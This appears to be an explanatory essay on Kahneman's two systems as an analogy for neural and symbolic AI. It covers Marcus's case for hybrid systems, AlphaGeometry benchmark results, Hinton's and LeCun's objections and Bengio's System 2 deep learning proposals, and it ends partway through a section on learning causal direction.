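# Kahneman's System 1 and System 2 as an analogy for neural and symbolic AI

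## Kahneman's two systems and the two traditions in AI

Dual-process theories in psychology divide human thinking into two kinds, quick and intuitive or slow and deliberate. The best known is Daniel Kahneman's, whose book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the labels System 1, for the quick kind, and System 2, for the slow kind, familiar well beyond psychology. Artificial intelligence (AI) is also divided, between neural networks, which learn from examples, and symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. Several researchers have compared the two divisions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, likens neural networks to System 1 and symbolic reasoning to System 2, and argues that AI needs both. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, uses the same labels for abilities that he wants neural networks themselves to acquire. Whether either use is sound depends partly on what the psychology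 claims, and psychologists disagree about that.

### What the two systems do

In *Of 2 Minds*, the book's first chapter as printed in *Scientific American*, Kahneman calls automatic thinking System 1. It is quick, takes little effort, and happens without any feeling of having decided to do it. People use it to hear hostility in a voice, read the words on a billboard, and answer 2 + 2. He calls mental work that needs attention System 2, and his main example is 17 × 24. Most people see at once that neither 123 nor 12,609 can be the answer, but they can't say offhand whether 568 is. To find out, they have to recall the procedure they learned at school and follow it step by step, holding the intermediate results in mind. Their pupils widen and their hearts beat faster until they find the answer, 408, or give up.

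Practice can move a task from System 2 to System 1. A chess master immediately sees a strong move that a beginner would have to work out.

In Kahneman's account, System 1 is always running and supplies impressions, intuitions and impulses. System 2 usually accepts them with little or no change, and they then become beliefs and actions. System 2 does more when System 1 has no answer, as with 17 × 24, or when the person notices something surprising or realizes they are about to make a mistake.

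A puzzle about a bat and a ball shows how this arrangement can fail. Together they cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer that comes to mind is ten cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Call the price of the ball *b*; the bat costs *b* + 1.00, so

*b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10, which gives 2*b* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.05.

In the bat-and-ball problem, the ball costs five cents and the bat $1.05. According to Kahneman's theory, a person who answers ten cents makes two mistakes, first having the wrong intuition and then accepting it without a check that takes a few seconds. The person may know the algebra needed to solve the problem. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman recalls that Amos Tversky put questions about sampling to experts at a meeting of mathematical psychologists, including the writers of two statistics textbooks.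 The experts greatly overestimated how likely a result from a small sample was to replicate.

Correcting an intuition does not remove it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the fins at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has just measured them.

Kahneman warns readers not to take the two systems literally. He calls them "fictitious characters" and says they are not systems in the ordinary sense of having interacting parts, and that neither is located in any one part of the brain. He uses "System 2 calculates products" as shorthand for the facts that mental arithmetic is voluntary, takes effort, is accompanied by dilated pupils, and should not be done while turning left through traffic. He offers the sentence as a description and agrees with colleagues that it does not explain how the calculation is done.

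This is a serious limitation for anyone hoping to base a machine design on the theory, and Kahneman's examples make it worse. His list for System 2 includes checking a complex logical argument, but also bracing for a starter's gun, looking for a woman with white hair, and walking faster than feels natural. All of these tasks require attention and are disrupted when attention is drawn away. He assigns 2 + 2 = 4 to System 1, even though it is arithmetic. The division between the systems depends on how much attention a task requires from the person doing it, and only loosely on what kind of problem it is.

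### Multiplication done two ways

The division in AI does concern machinery. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gives a description of neural networks that still serves ("connectionism" is an older name for the approach). A network consists of many simple units, each holding a number called its activation. In the common case a unit takes the activation of every unit connected to it, multiplies each by the strength, or weight, of the connection, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function:

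*a*ⱼ = *f*(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ)

The user sets the activations of the input units, activation spreads through the network, and the activations of the output units encode the answer. The weights play the role of the program in an ordinary computer, but they are usually set by a learning procedure instead of a programmer. The procedure adjusts them over many sample pairs of input and output until the network's outputs are close to the correct ones. Deep learning trains networks with many layers of units in this way.

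Symbolic AI works with discrete symbols that stand for things, and with rules for manipulating them. Logic, algebra, most ordinary code and written multiplication all work this way. To multiply 17 by 24 on paper, a person first multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28, writes 8 and carries 2. Multiplying 1 by 4 and adding the 2 gives 6, so the first line is 68. The second line is 2 times 17, shifted one place, which is 340, and the two lines add up to 408. A program for this needs only a table of single-digit products and a few rules for carrying, shifting and adding. It works on numbers of any length, including numbers no one has multiplied before, and a person can check every line.

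A small neural network can learn the same task from examples. Suppose a programmer trains one on several thousand products of two-digit numbers but leaves out 17 × 24. The network contains no instruction to carry. Given 17 and 24, it will probably produce a number close to 408, and possibly 408 itself, because neighbouring cases such as 16 × 25 = 400 and 18 × 23 = 414 have shaped its weights. But the training does not guarantee that it will do as well with six-digit numbers. Performing well on cases that differ systematically from the training data is called out-of-distribution generalisation, and a good part of the argument between Marcus and his critics is about it.

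Multiplication is a favourable example for symbolic AI because people worked out its rules long ago. No one has a comparable procedure for recognising that a face is angry. Smolensky says researchers turned to networks partly because rule-based programs had proved too brittle to match human expertise, and because writing down common sense as rules seemed impractical.

Neural networks run on ordinary digital computers, and each kind of machine can simulate the other, so in one sense both neural and symbolic AI manipulate symbols. Smolensky distinguishes them by what the symbols stand for. The symbols in a program that simulates a network stand for activations and weights, while those in a program that does schoolbook arithmetic stand for the things the task is about, digits and carries. The term "symbolic AI" usually refers to programs of the second kind.

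### Do the features belong together?

The analogy between Kahneman's two systems and the two traditions in AI depends on each system's features occurring together. Intuition is fast, automatic and associative, and a neural network appears to be too. Deliberation is slow and follows steps and rules, as a symbolic program does. If a mental process can be fast and rule-following, or slow and associative, then we can't infer much about which system a machine resembles from just one of these features.

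Some psychologists have directly criticised the grouping of these features into two systems. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that two-system theories lacked conceptual clarity and that the supposed features often fail to appear together. In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh criticise a typology in which one type of process is intentional, controllable, conscious and inefficient, and the other is the opposite on all four counts. They argue that it lacks empirical support, contradicts established findings and is internally incoherent. Driving on an empty road, which Kahneman assigns to System 1, illustrates their criticism because it takes almost no effort but is fully intentional, so it fits neither type.

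The main defence had come five years earlier, in Evans and Stanovich's *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). They concede that the features do not reliably occur together, but argue that a sound theory does not require this. In their view, two or three features define the types of thinking, and the rest usually accompany them.

| | Type 1 (intuitive) | Type 2 (reflective) |
|---|---|---|
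| Defining | Autonomous; does not require working memory | Requires working memory; allows hypothetical thinking |
| Typical only | Fast, parallel, nonconscious, automatic, associative | Slow, serial, conscious, controlled, rule-based |

Working memory is the small store in which a person holds material while using it, as with the 68 in the multiplication. Hypothetical thinking means imagining a situation without confusing it with what one believes to be true. Evans and Stanovich call the underlying operation cognitive decoupling. They had also stopped using the labels System 1 and System 2, which Stanovich introduced in 1999, because the labels imply that exactly two systems underlie the two types. In their view, Type 1 processes come from many different systems. When Melnikoff and Bargh renewed the criticism, Pennycook and colleagues, including Evans and Stanovich, gave a similar reply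 in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018).

Some evidence that the two kinds of thinking really differ comes from experiments that disrupt one and not the other. In three experiments that Evans and two colleagues published in 1983, participants 71% of the time accepted the argument "nothing addictive is cheap; some cigarettes are cheap; so some addictive things are not cigarettes." Its conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. They accepted an argument of the same form only 10% of the time when it concluded that some millionaires are not rich. In later experiments, participants reasoned under time pressure or while holding something else in memory. Their logical accuracy fell, and belief influenced their answers more. If these conditions had only made the task harder, we would expect more guessing, which would weaken the influence of both logic and belief.

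That is decent evidence that deliberation draws on something intuition can do without. It does little to support the comparison with AI, which rests on the features "associative" and "rule-based", both in the lower row of the table. As early as 2006, Evans objected to calling System 2 rule-based, arguing that any automatic process a computer can model follows rules in some sense. Evans and Stanovich fairly add that the rules for running a neural network are not what people usually mean by rule-based thought. But their two defining features concern how a process draws on memory and what it lets a person consider, not whether it runs on symbols or weights.

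Speed is no better as a marker. In *Dual-process theories, cognitive architectures, and hybrid neural-symbolic models*, Sun reports that simulations of human performance support the usual view for skills, where implicit processes are generally faster than explicit ones. For knowledge of facts and concepts, implicit processes are generally not faster. Sun cites Helie and Sun (2010) on incubation, in which someone stops thinking about a problem and the solution comes to them later. If incubation counts as intuition, then intuition can take hours. This evidence comes from modelling, so it is only as strong as the model, though it fits the common experience of remembering a name the next morning.

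In *Dual-process theories of thought as potential architectures for developing neuro-symbolic AI models*, Gronchi and Perini (2024) describe a proposal by the psychologist Wim De Neys that System 1 produces at least two sorts of intuitive responses, one from familiar associations and one from elementary principles of logic and probability. The feeling of conflict in a problem like the bat and ball could then come from two conflicting intuitions. For AI, Gronchi and Perini ask what the symbolic process is for if a process without explicit symbols can solve structured problems correctly.

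One account models System 1 with symbolic rules, contrary to the usual pairing. *Clarifying System 1 & 2 through the Common Model of Cognition* (Conway-Smith and West, 2023) uses a blueprint shared by many computer models of the mind. In this blueprint, fast automatic behaviour comes from if-then rules, a classic symbolic device, which fire when working memory contains a matching condition. The paper also concludes that both systems need working memory, which would undercut one of the features Evans and Stanovich use to define the two systems. That conclusion depends on accepting the blueprint, but the paper still shows that serious researchers have modelled intuition with symbolic rules.

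Whether a machine counts as System 1 or System 2 depends on which feature one uses to classify it. A language model is a neural network, so it counts as System 1 if the criterion is learned association. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, instead uses the slow, sequential production of text as the criterion and calls language models "quintessential System 2 machines".

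### An older pairing

Smolensky linked two kinds of thought to two kinds of computation in 1988, well before Kahneman's book. He distinguished a "conscious rule interpreter", which people use when they follow instructions they could put into words, from an "intuitive processor", which handles perception, practised movement, fluent speech and the hunches of experts. A physics student applying a textbook formula relies on the rule interpreter, while an experienced physicist relies largely on the intuitive processor. Smolensky proposed that the intuitive processor is a neural network, rejecting the traditional assumption among AI researchers that it also follows rules, only unconsciously.

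Smolensky proposed running the rule interpreter on the network itself, rather than taking the obvious route of attaching a symbolic program. He allowed that such a hybrid might be useful in practice, but he questioned how its two parts would communicate, how it would change as practice turned rule-following into intuition, and why it would make the mistakes in logic that people make. A network that had learned language could store rules as patterns of activity, retrieve each one when its condition was met, and carry it out, one rule at a time. Each performance would also train the network, until its weights produced the answer before it had retrieved the first rule.

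Smolensky's proposal was a sketch, and he said that no one could yet build it. As an example of what it might be good for, he described a mathematical proof in which the intuitive processor proposes the steps and the rule interpreter checks them.

Unlike Smolensky, Sun proposed a neural level for implicit thought and a separate symbolic level for explicit thought, first in a 1994 book and later in a computer model of the mind called Clarion. The two levels hold much the same content in different forms, and Sun's explanation for having both is that they work better together than either would alone. Smolensky and Sun thus agreed that intuition is neural but disagreed about whether deliberation needs a separate mechanism, which is roughly what Bengio and Marcus disagree about today.

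Psychologists took up the pairing in the 1990s. Sloman (1996), in *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning*, contrasted an associative system, whose computations reflect similarity and closeness in time, with a rule-based system that operates on symbolic structures containing variables. This vocabulary comes from the debate over neural networks, and Sloman discussed Smolensky's intuitive processor in making the case. The division was never clear-cut. Bayesian networks, for example, reason with probabilities and weigh many soft constraints at once, as the associative system is supposed to, but they also follow explicit rules.

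Three years later, Stanovich introduced the labels System 1 and System 2 to group the dozen or so two-process theories then in circulation, and Kahneman took the labels from Stanovich and Richard West. Peter Wason and Evans were already working on dual processes in reasoning in the 1970s, and Sun traces the general idea back to William James and Kant. But the part of the distinction that matters most for AI, the contrast between association and rules that operate on symbols, draws heavily on computing. Neural networks resemble System 1 partly because psychologists described System 1 with neural networks in mind.

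## Marcus's mapping, his argument for hybrid systems, and the critics

Gary Marcus (2024) makes the comparison in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, a 28 July essay about two mathematics systems from Google DeepMind. He matches System 1 to the quick intuition that neural networks draw from familiar examples, and System 2 to formal logic and other explicit reasoning tools. Researchers call a system that combines neural networks with such tools neurosymbolic, or hybrid. Marcus concludes that without one "there can be no path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the breadth of human ability).

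Many other AI researchers had already drawn the comparison, as d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) remark in *Neurosymbolic AI*. *Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey of the field, calls the resemblance striking.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020) are more careful, calling the analogy "a very loose parallel". Human System 1 has a basic grasp of causes and considerable common sense, and they saw neither in the machine learning of the time. Human System 2 handles one hard problem at a time because each takes full attention, and they ask whether a machine should copy that or reason along several lines at once. They mostly take design questions from Kahneman, such as when a system should switch from its fast methods to its slow ones. It might switch when the fast ones find no answer, when a mistake would be serious, or when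 someone will want an explanation. These questions are useful even if the fast methods are not neural.

### The argument for hybrids

Marcus was already arguing for hybrids in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), ten years before Kahneman's book, and the argument needs neither of Kahneman's systems:

1. Neural networks are reliable near their training examples and unreliable far from them.
2. General intelligence requires abstract reasoning that stays reliable on unfamiliar cases.
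3. Reasoning of that kind requires explicit operations on variables.
4. Operations on variables do not provide a way to learn from large amounts of data, and neural networks do.
5. General intelligence therefore requires a hybrid.

None of the four premises depends on the analogy. The claims about networks and variables rest on evidence from computing and psychology, and the standard of reliability comes from what we expect of an ordinary adult, not from a theory of how adults think. Kahneman's theory provides a separate and much weaker argument for the conclusion: people have two systems and need both, so a machine with only one looks incomplete.

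In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) describes a small experiment in which a network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers. Its training examples are all even numbers, such as 0010 and 1010, so they end in 0. After training, the network correctly copies new even numbers such as 1100, but given 1111, it typically returns 1110. A person who has seen the same examples returns 1111.

The way the weights change explains the failure. In backpropagation, the usual training method, each example changes the weight from unit *i* to unit *j* in proportion to

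δⱼ *a*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is the activation of the sending unit and δⱼ is the receiving unit's share of the error. The last input digit is 0 in every training example, so *a*ᵢ is 0 and the weights leading out of that unit never change. Meanwhile the last output unit learns to give 0 every time, because 0 has always been correct. The network has no reason to treat the fourth digit like the other three.

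A program containing the rule *f*(*x*) = *x* avoids the problem because the rule works for every number, including numbers the program has never processed. Marcus lists four things the program relies on: a variable (*x*), an instance (1111), a binding that temporarily links the two, and an operation that applies to whatever the variable is bound to.

An engineer could also fix the network by making all four positions share the same weights, so that whatever it learns about one digit applies to the rest. Marcus grants that this one problem has any number of fixes. The experiment shows that one common design fails to extrapolate and that extrapolation depends on the design, but it does not show that every network needs explicit variables.

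Marcus roughly compares language models to a multiplication table. A child who knows the table up to 12 × 12 can't look up 13 × 14 and must calculate it. The language models of 2024 were markedly better at multiplying four-digit numbers than six-digit ones, and they tended to give stock answers to altered riddles. For example, ChatGPT answered "his mother" to a reworked riddle in which the mother was already dead. Models have improved a great deal since, so this part of the evidence is already dated.

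The evidence that people use variables has held up better, but it complicates the mapping. In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants who had heard patterns such as "la ta ta" recognised the same pattern in new syllables. Marcus and Steven Pinker had earlier proposed that children form regular English past tenses with a rule, adding *-ed*, and retrieve irregular ones from something like a neural network. Both claims, if correct, support the view that people operate on variables. But infants recognise these patterns without deliberating, and fluent speakers say "walked" without stopping to work it out, so by Kahneman's criteria these are System 1 abilities. If Marcus is right about infants and verbs, people routinely manipulate symbols by intuition.

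Marcus has never claimed that a hybrid would be enough. *The Next Decade in AI* calls hybrids "surely not sufficient" and says AI also needs a large store of abstract and causal knowledge, ways of reasoning with it, and internal models of the world that a system updates as events unfold. Marcus told MIT Technology Review that AI will need at least deep learning plus classical AI. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) repeats the caveat but softens the claim that hybrids are necessary, calling the approach "likely necessary for progress". That is easier to defend than the flat statement in 2024 that there is no other path.

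### AlphaGeometry

Marcus's best example is AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind described in terms of thinking fast and slow. It pairs a language model with a symbolic deduction engine, a program that applies the rules of geometry to the known facts about a figure until nothing new follows. If these deductions don't prove the theorem, the language model adds something to the figure, usually a new point, and the engine runs again. The loop repeats until the engine finds a proof or the system runs out of attempts.

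Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The language model proposes adding the midpoint D of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD have matching sides (AB = AC, BD = CD, and both contain AD), so the engine can deduce that they are congruent and that the two angles are equal. The deduction is routine once D is there, but choosing D is harder to reduce to rules because there are endlessly many points to choose from and most would be useless.

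*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh et al., 2024) tested AlphaGeometry on 30 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It also tested the symbolic engine without the language model, both on its own and with hand-written rules of thumb for choosing new points. Later that year, *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha et al., 2024) tried a purely symbolic alternative. Wu's method, which dates from the 1970s, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and checks algebraically whether the conclusion follows.

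| System | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for new points | 18 |
| Engine with Wu's method, no neural network | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | 27 |

A hybrid got the highest score, as Marcus would expect. With the language model, the engine solved eleven more problems than it did alone, a large gain. But a program with no neural network came within four problems of AlphaGeometry, so the value of the "intuitive" half depends heavily on how good the symbolic half already is. These results show that hybrids can work very well, but they can't show that general intelligence requires one, since olympiad geometry is a narrow subject for which mathematicians already have a complete formal language.

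Marcus raises a related problem with the systems that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad, an improved AlphaGeometry and a new system called AlphaProof. In AlphaProof, as he understands it, a language model feeds a search through formal proofs, and Lean, a symbolic program called a proof assistant, verifies every step. A symbolic reasoner needs someone or something to put the world into symbols first, and in 2024 DeepMind still needed people to translate the problems into formal language before either system could start.

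The split between fast and slow is also less clear than DeepMind's description suggests. Symbolic programs generated the artificial examples that trained the language model, so its fast suggestions about where to put a point were learned from the results of explicit deduction. Still, this resembles how practice moves a skill from System 2 to System 1.

### What Kahneman said about AI

Kahneman himself compared AI to System 1 in a January 2017 talk, some months after DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players. Leaf (2017) reports in *Why Daniel Kahneman Is Really Excited About AI* that Kahneman called Go "a game of intuition" and said AI seemed to be mimicking the intuitive skills of System 1. This impressed him because he considered the logic of System 2 much easier to program.

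AlphaGo is an awkward example, though. As Marcus points out, it combines neural networks that evaluate positions with an explicit search through possible moves, and it plays worse without the search.

Kahneman's later comments are harder to fit to the mapping. At a conference in early 2020 he said that System 1 "certainly knows language" and that System 2 involves some manipulation of symbols. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb took this as support for adding a reasoning layer to deep learning. The comment about System 2 does support their view, but the one about language counts against it, since words are symbols and the mapping assigns symbols to System 2.

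Kahneman made this difficulty explicit on 23 December 2020, at an online event that Marcus moderated. The organisers' page for *AI Debate 2* (2020) lists his contribution as "System 1 is not non-symbolic". In the automatically generated transcript on HackerNoon, Kahneman says that any activity we would call non-symbolic belongs to System 1, but that System 1 as a whole is much too rich to be called non-symbolic. In his account, intuitive thoughts come in language, and System 1 also holds a representation of the world, which it uses to detect surprising events. Because surprise is automatic, he puts common sense and causality in System 1 as well.

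On this view, everything non-symbolic is intuitive, but much of what is intuitive is symbolic. System 2 can still be paired with symbols, but the main reason for pairing System 1 with neural networks no longer holds unless the networks also handle symbols. In *Thoughts on AI Debate 2*, gigasquid, who watched the talk, drew much the same lesson, calling the abstraction "leaky" because human System 1 includes a model of the world that the AI version lacked.

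Marcus most wants symbolic machinery to help provide causal knowledge, common sense and a model of the world, and Belle and Marcus argue that hybrids are likely necessary mainly because AI needs world models. Kahneman assigns all three to System 1, the fast system. Marcus may still be right that AI needs them and that symbols are the way to get them, but he would then be using symbols to repair the machine's System 1.

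### Hinton's and LeCun's objections

The best-known opponents of hybrid systems are Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio for their work on deep learning. Their objections, as Marcus reports them, concern engineering and have little to do with Kahneman.

Hinton has compared hybrids to bolting petrol engines onto electric ones. His 2015 comparison with the luminiferous aether is more interesting. Physicists once believed that light must travel through this substance because the other waves they knew travelled through something. Hinton thinks belief in symbolic reasoning rests on the same mistake, an analogy with the only systems people knew that had the required properties. His argument challenges Marcus's premise about variables. *The Next Decade in AI* calls symbolic operations "the only known solution" to reliable abstraction, but they may just be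 the first solution people found.

Marcus replies that Hinton has not explained at any length why hybrids are a bad idea, and that browsers and operating systems already run on symbols. He also answers the common complaint that symbols are biologically implausible. Neuroscientists have not found a mechanism for them in the brain, he says, but they haven't found the one behind a grandmaster's chess either, and AI could use symbols even if brains did not. These are fair replies to someone who wants symbols banned, but they do not address Hinton's point about the missing alternative, which Marcus concedes deep learning might conceivably provide.

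LeCun's objection, which Marcus quotes in the 2024 essay, is technical. The training procedure needs small changes in the weights to make small changes in the error. A logical statement is either true or false, and a small nudge usually changes nothing, so the procedure gets no guidance. Marcus calls this a failure of imagination, and there is a concrete answer in a method that d'Avila Garcez and Lamb describe, Logic Tensor Networks. It replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. One standard formula for the truth of "if P then Q" is

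min(1, 1 − *p* + *q*)

where *p* and *q* are the degrees of truth of P and Q. Suppose a network is 0.9 sure that a picture shows a cat and 0.3 sure that it shows an animal. The rule "if it is a cat, it is an animal" then has a truth of 0.4, and training can raise that by nudging *p* down or *q* up. The answer has a price, though. Belle and Marcus acknowledge that a network trained this way may still break the rule afterwards, which gives up some of the reliability that made symbols attractive. AlphaGeometry keeps its rules exact by leaving the engine outside the network, so no adjustment ever has to pass through it.

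LeCun had sounded closer to Marcus two years earlier. In a 2022 essay with the philosopher Jacob Browning, he accepted that human-like AI needs symbol manipulation but suggested that networks could learn it. Marcus replied in Noema that year that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid" and called their position a reversal of decades of history.

That reply protects the conclusion by widening it. If an ordinary network can become a hybrid through training, its success would not refute Marcus, and researchers would have to examine its internal workings to find out who was right. Marcus accepts this in *The Next Decade in AI*. If a successful network's parts turn out to correspond to variables, bindings and operations, he counts it as a victory for both sides, and if none of them do, as a defeat for symbols. This is a real test, but it is much harder to carry out than checking whether a system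 contains a logic engine.

### A defence from complexity theory

Riedmiller (2025), in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, tries to give the mapping a more rigorous basis. Riedmiller describes System 1 as making fast, approximate, implicit inferences and System 2 as making slow, accurate, explicit ones, and matches neural networks to System 1 and symbolic systems to System 2. The thesis then uses complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to argue that intelligence needs both systems when memory, time and data are limited.

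Set cover, a standard problem that Riedmiller also uses, shows the trade-off between speed and accuracy. The task is to cover the numbers 1 to 6 with as few of these sets as possible: {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. A quick method always takes the set that covers the most remaining numbers. It starts with {1, 2, 3, 4} and then has to add both other sets, using all three. An exact method compares combinations and finds that {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6} are enough, but with 30 sets there are over a billion combinations.

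This is a good reason to give a machine both a method that needs little computation and one that needs more. It is a weaker reason to make the first method neural, because "take the set that covers the most" is an explicit rule that a symbolic program can follow. In Riedmiller's description, the link between System 1 and neural networks is the word "implicit", which refers to how a system represents things, not how much computation it needs.

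Representation is also separate from machinery. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb distinguish a localist representation, in which each concept has its own identifier, from a distributed one, in which a concept is a pattern of many numbers. Symbolic programs use localist representations, and neural networks usually use distributed ones, though they can be localist too. Marcus's argument for hybrids is about representation and machinery. Only the comparison to Kahneman brings in speed and effort, and Roitman notes that even in people a process can be both fast and deliberate.

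| What the analogy bundles | System 1 and neural networks | System 2 and symbolic programs | A case that breaks the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast | Slow | A pocket calculator follows explicit rules and gives 17 × 24 at once |
| Conscious effort | None | Attention and strain | On Marcus's account, speakers add *-ed* by rule without trying |
| Form of representation | Patterns of many numbers | Discrete symbols | Kahneman's System 1 knows language |
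| Machinery | A trained network | Explicit rules and variables | The human brain does both kinds of thinking with neurons |

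## Bengio's System 2 deep learning

Brains do both kinds of thinking with neurons, and Bengio hopes that neural networks can learn to do the same. He presented the idea in *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, a keynote at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in Vancouver on 11 December 2019. One slide labels Kahneman's System 1 (intuitive, fast, unconscious, non-linguistic, habitual) "Current DL" (deep learning) and System 2 (slow, logical, sequential, conscious, linguistic) "Future DL".

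Bengio treats the two systems as stages in the development of deep learning, whereas Marcus assigns them to two kinds of machine. Describing System 1 as "non-linguistic" fits Kahneman's account poorly, because he puts a good deal of language in System 1. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) uses the better criterion of whether people can put the knowledge into words. Most people can't explain how they keep a bicycle upright, so that knowledge belongs to System 1, even though they can name the skill and reason about it.

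### What was missing

Goyal and Bengio considered larger datasets and more computing power important but insufficient. Like Marcus, they were most concerned about out-of-distribution generalisation. People cope with unfamiliar conditions by paying attention. A driver can chat with a passenger on the usual route home, but may have to ask for quiet when they meet a road block.

Bengio also wanted networks to recombine what they know, the way someone trapped in a car can work out that a headrest will break the window without having seen it done. He wanted them to learn causes too. A formula in which a country's output grows by 5% a year may fit past data but fail when conditions change, whereas *E* = *mc*² still holds.

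The keynote's wish list includes "manipulating variables, instances, references & indirection", which is similar to what Marcus asks for, but Bengio did not want to attach a logic engine. He objected that classical symbolic AI does not learn efficiently from large amounts of data, handles uncertainty badly, and uses symbols with no connection to perception. He also objected that it has to search through too many possibilities, whereas people rely on intuition to suggest a few good ones. These objections have less force against hybrids such as AlphaGeometry, which gets its suggestions from a trained network, than against purely symbolic AI.

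Bengio instead proposed changing the networks' design and training to favour the right kind of solution, a built-in preference that researchers call an inductive bias. Image networks have long had such a bias because they share weights across the whole picture, and an engineer could repair Marcus's digit-copying network the same way. Some inductive bias is unavoidable, because the "no free lunch" theorem shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. Bengio put this theorem at the start of *Deep Learning for System 2 Processing*, a talk at the AAAI conference in New York on 9 February 2020, in which he kept the labels "Current DL" and "Future DL".

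Goyal and Bengio describe inductive biases as "training data in disguise", meaning that enough extra data can make up for a missing one. They also list scaling up networks as a possible way to close the gap with human thought. Both concessions weaken the case for new designs.

### A few variables at a time

Bengio's central technical idea is older than the keynote. In *The Consciousness Prior* (2017) he starts from theories in which consciousness is a bottleneck: the brain does a great deal at once, but only a few items at a time get through to influence everything else. "Consciousness" here means what someone is attending to at the moment, and a prior is an assumption made before seeing the data. The proposed system works in four steps:

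1. A network combines the new input *x*ₜ with its previous state to produce a large "unconscious" state, *h*ₜ = *F*(*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁).
2. Attention selects a few elements of *h*ₜ, which form a small "conscious" state *c*ₜ.
3. The system stores *c*ₜ in memory, where it affects later steps.
4. Training favours conscious states that help to predict what comes next.

This only works if a few variables are enough to make good predictions. "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" mentions very few things and is nearly always right. Nobody can do the same with the pixels of a photograph, where three of them say little about a fourth. Bengio therefore assumes that high-level variables, the kind that have names, form a sparse factor graph. blumx116 (2020), in a review of *The Consciousness Prior*, writes out the formula:

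*P*(*S*) = (1/*Z*) ∏ᵢ *f*ᵢ(*S*ᵢ)

*S* is the set of all the variables, and each *S*ᵢ contains only a few of them. The factor *f*ᵢ scores how well the values of those few go together, and *Z* scales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. A full table of probabilities for ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 entries. If nine factors of two variables each are enough to represent the distribution, their tables have only 36 entries in total.

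Bengio hoped that training a network under this assumption would lead it to discover variables for which the assumption is true. But as blumx116 points out, the proposal is vague about how to do this in practice and came without experiments.

### Modules that compete

Marcus says that reasoning requires binding variables to instances. Goyal and Bengio reply that attention, which language models already use, does a soft version of this. Every object has a key, roughly its name or type, and a value, its content. Part of the network sends out a query, and the attention mechanism compares the query with all the keys:

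Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of a key. The softmax function turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose a query for "something that can fall" gets a score of 3 with a ball and 0 with a wall. The weights are then about 0.95 and 0.05, so the output is mostly the ball's value. If a phone replaces the ball, the same computation applies to the phone, much as *f*(*x*) = *x* applies to any number. But attention's bindings are weaker than a symbolic program's, which are exact, because the output still includes a little of the wall's value. Goyal and Bengio acknowledge that attention still lacked firm choices and a good way of deciding which pieces of knowledge to combine.

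Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) built a network along these lines in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*. They split it into a handful of modules, each with its own weights and memory. At each step, every module sends a query to the input, which includes an added blank entry. Only the modules that give the least attention to the blank entry update their memories, and they then read from the memories of all the modules. The researchers reasoned that much of the world works this way, as when two balls move independently until they collide.

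In one test, a network read a short sequence, waited through blank steps and then reproduced the sequence. After training with 50 blank steps, the modular network still made essentially no errors with 200, while an LSTM, an older design with a single memory, did badly. In another test, the networks read images of handwritten digits pixel by pixel. They trained on images of 14 × 14 pixels and then had to classify larger ones.

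| Accuracy (%) | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six modules, four active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| Six modules, five active | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| Six modules, all active | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
| LSTM of the same size | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Transformer (the design used in language models) | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

With four active modules the gain was large, but with five the network did worse than the LSTM at 19 × 19. Even the best version got most of the largest images wrong. The modules also improved results on Atari games. They still beat the LSTM there after the researchers removed the competition for input, so competition can't fully explain the improvement. Goyal and colleagues say they were not trying to beat highly tuned systems. Their results support modular design on small problems but don't show whether it matters on large ones.

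### Finding the cause

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, tried to teach a network which of two variables causes the other. Data from a single setting usually can't settle this, because

*P*(*A*) *P*(*B* | *A*) = *P*(*B*) *P*(*A* | *B*)

and a model built either way round fits equally well. Their idea was to change something and see which model recovers faster.

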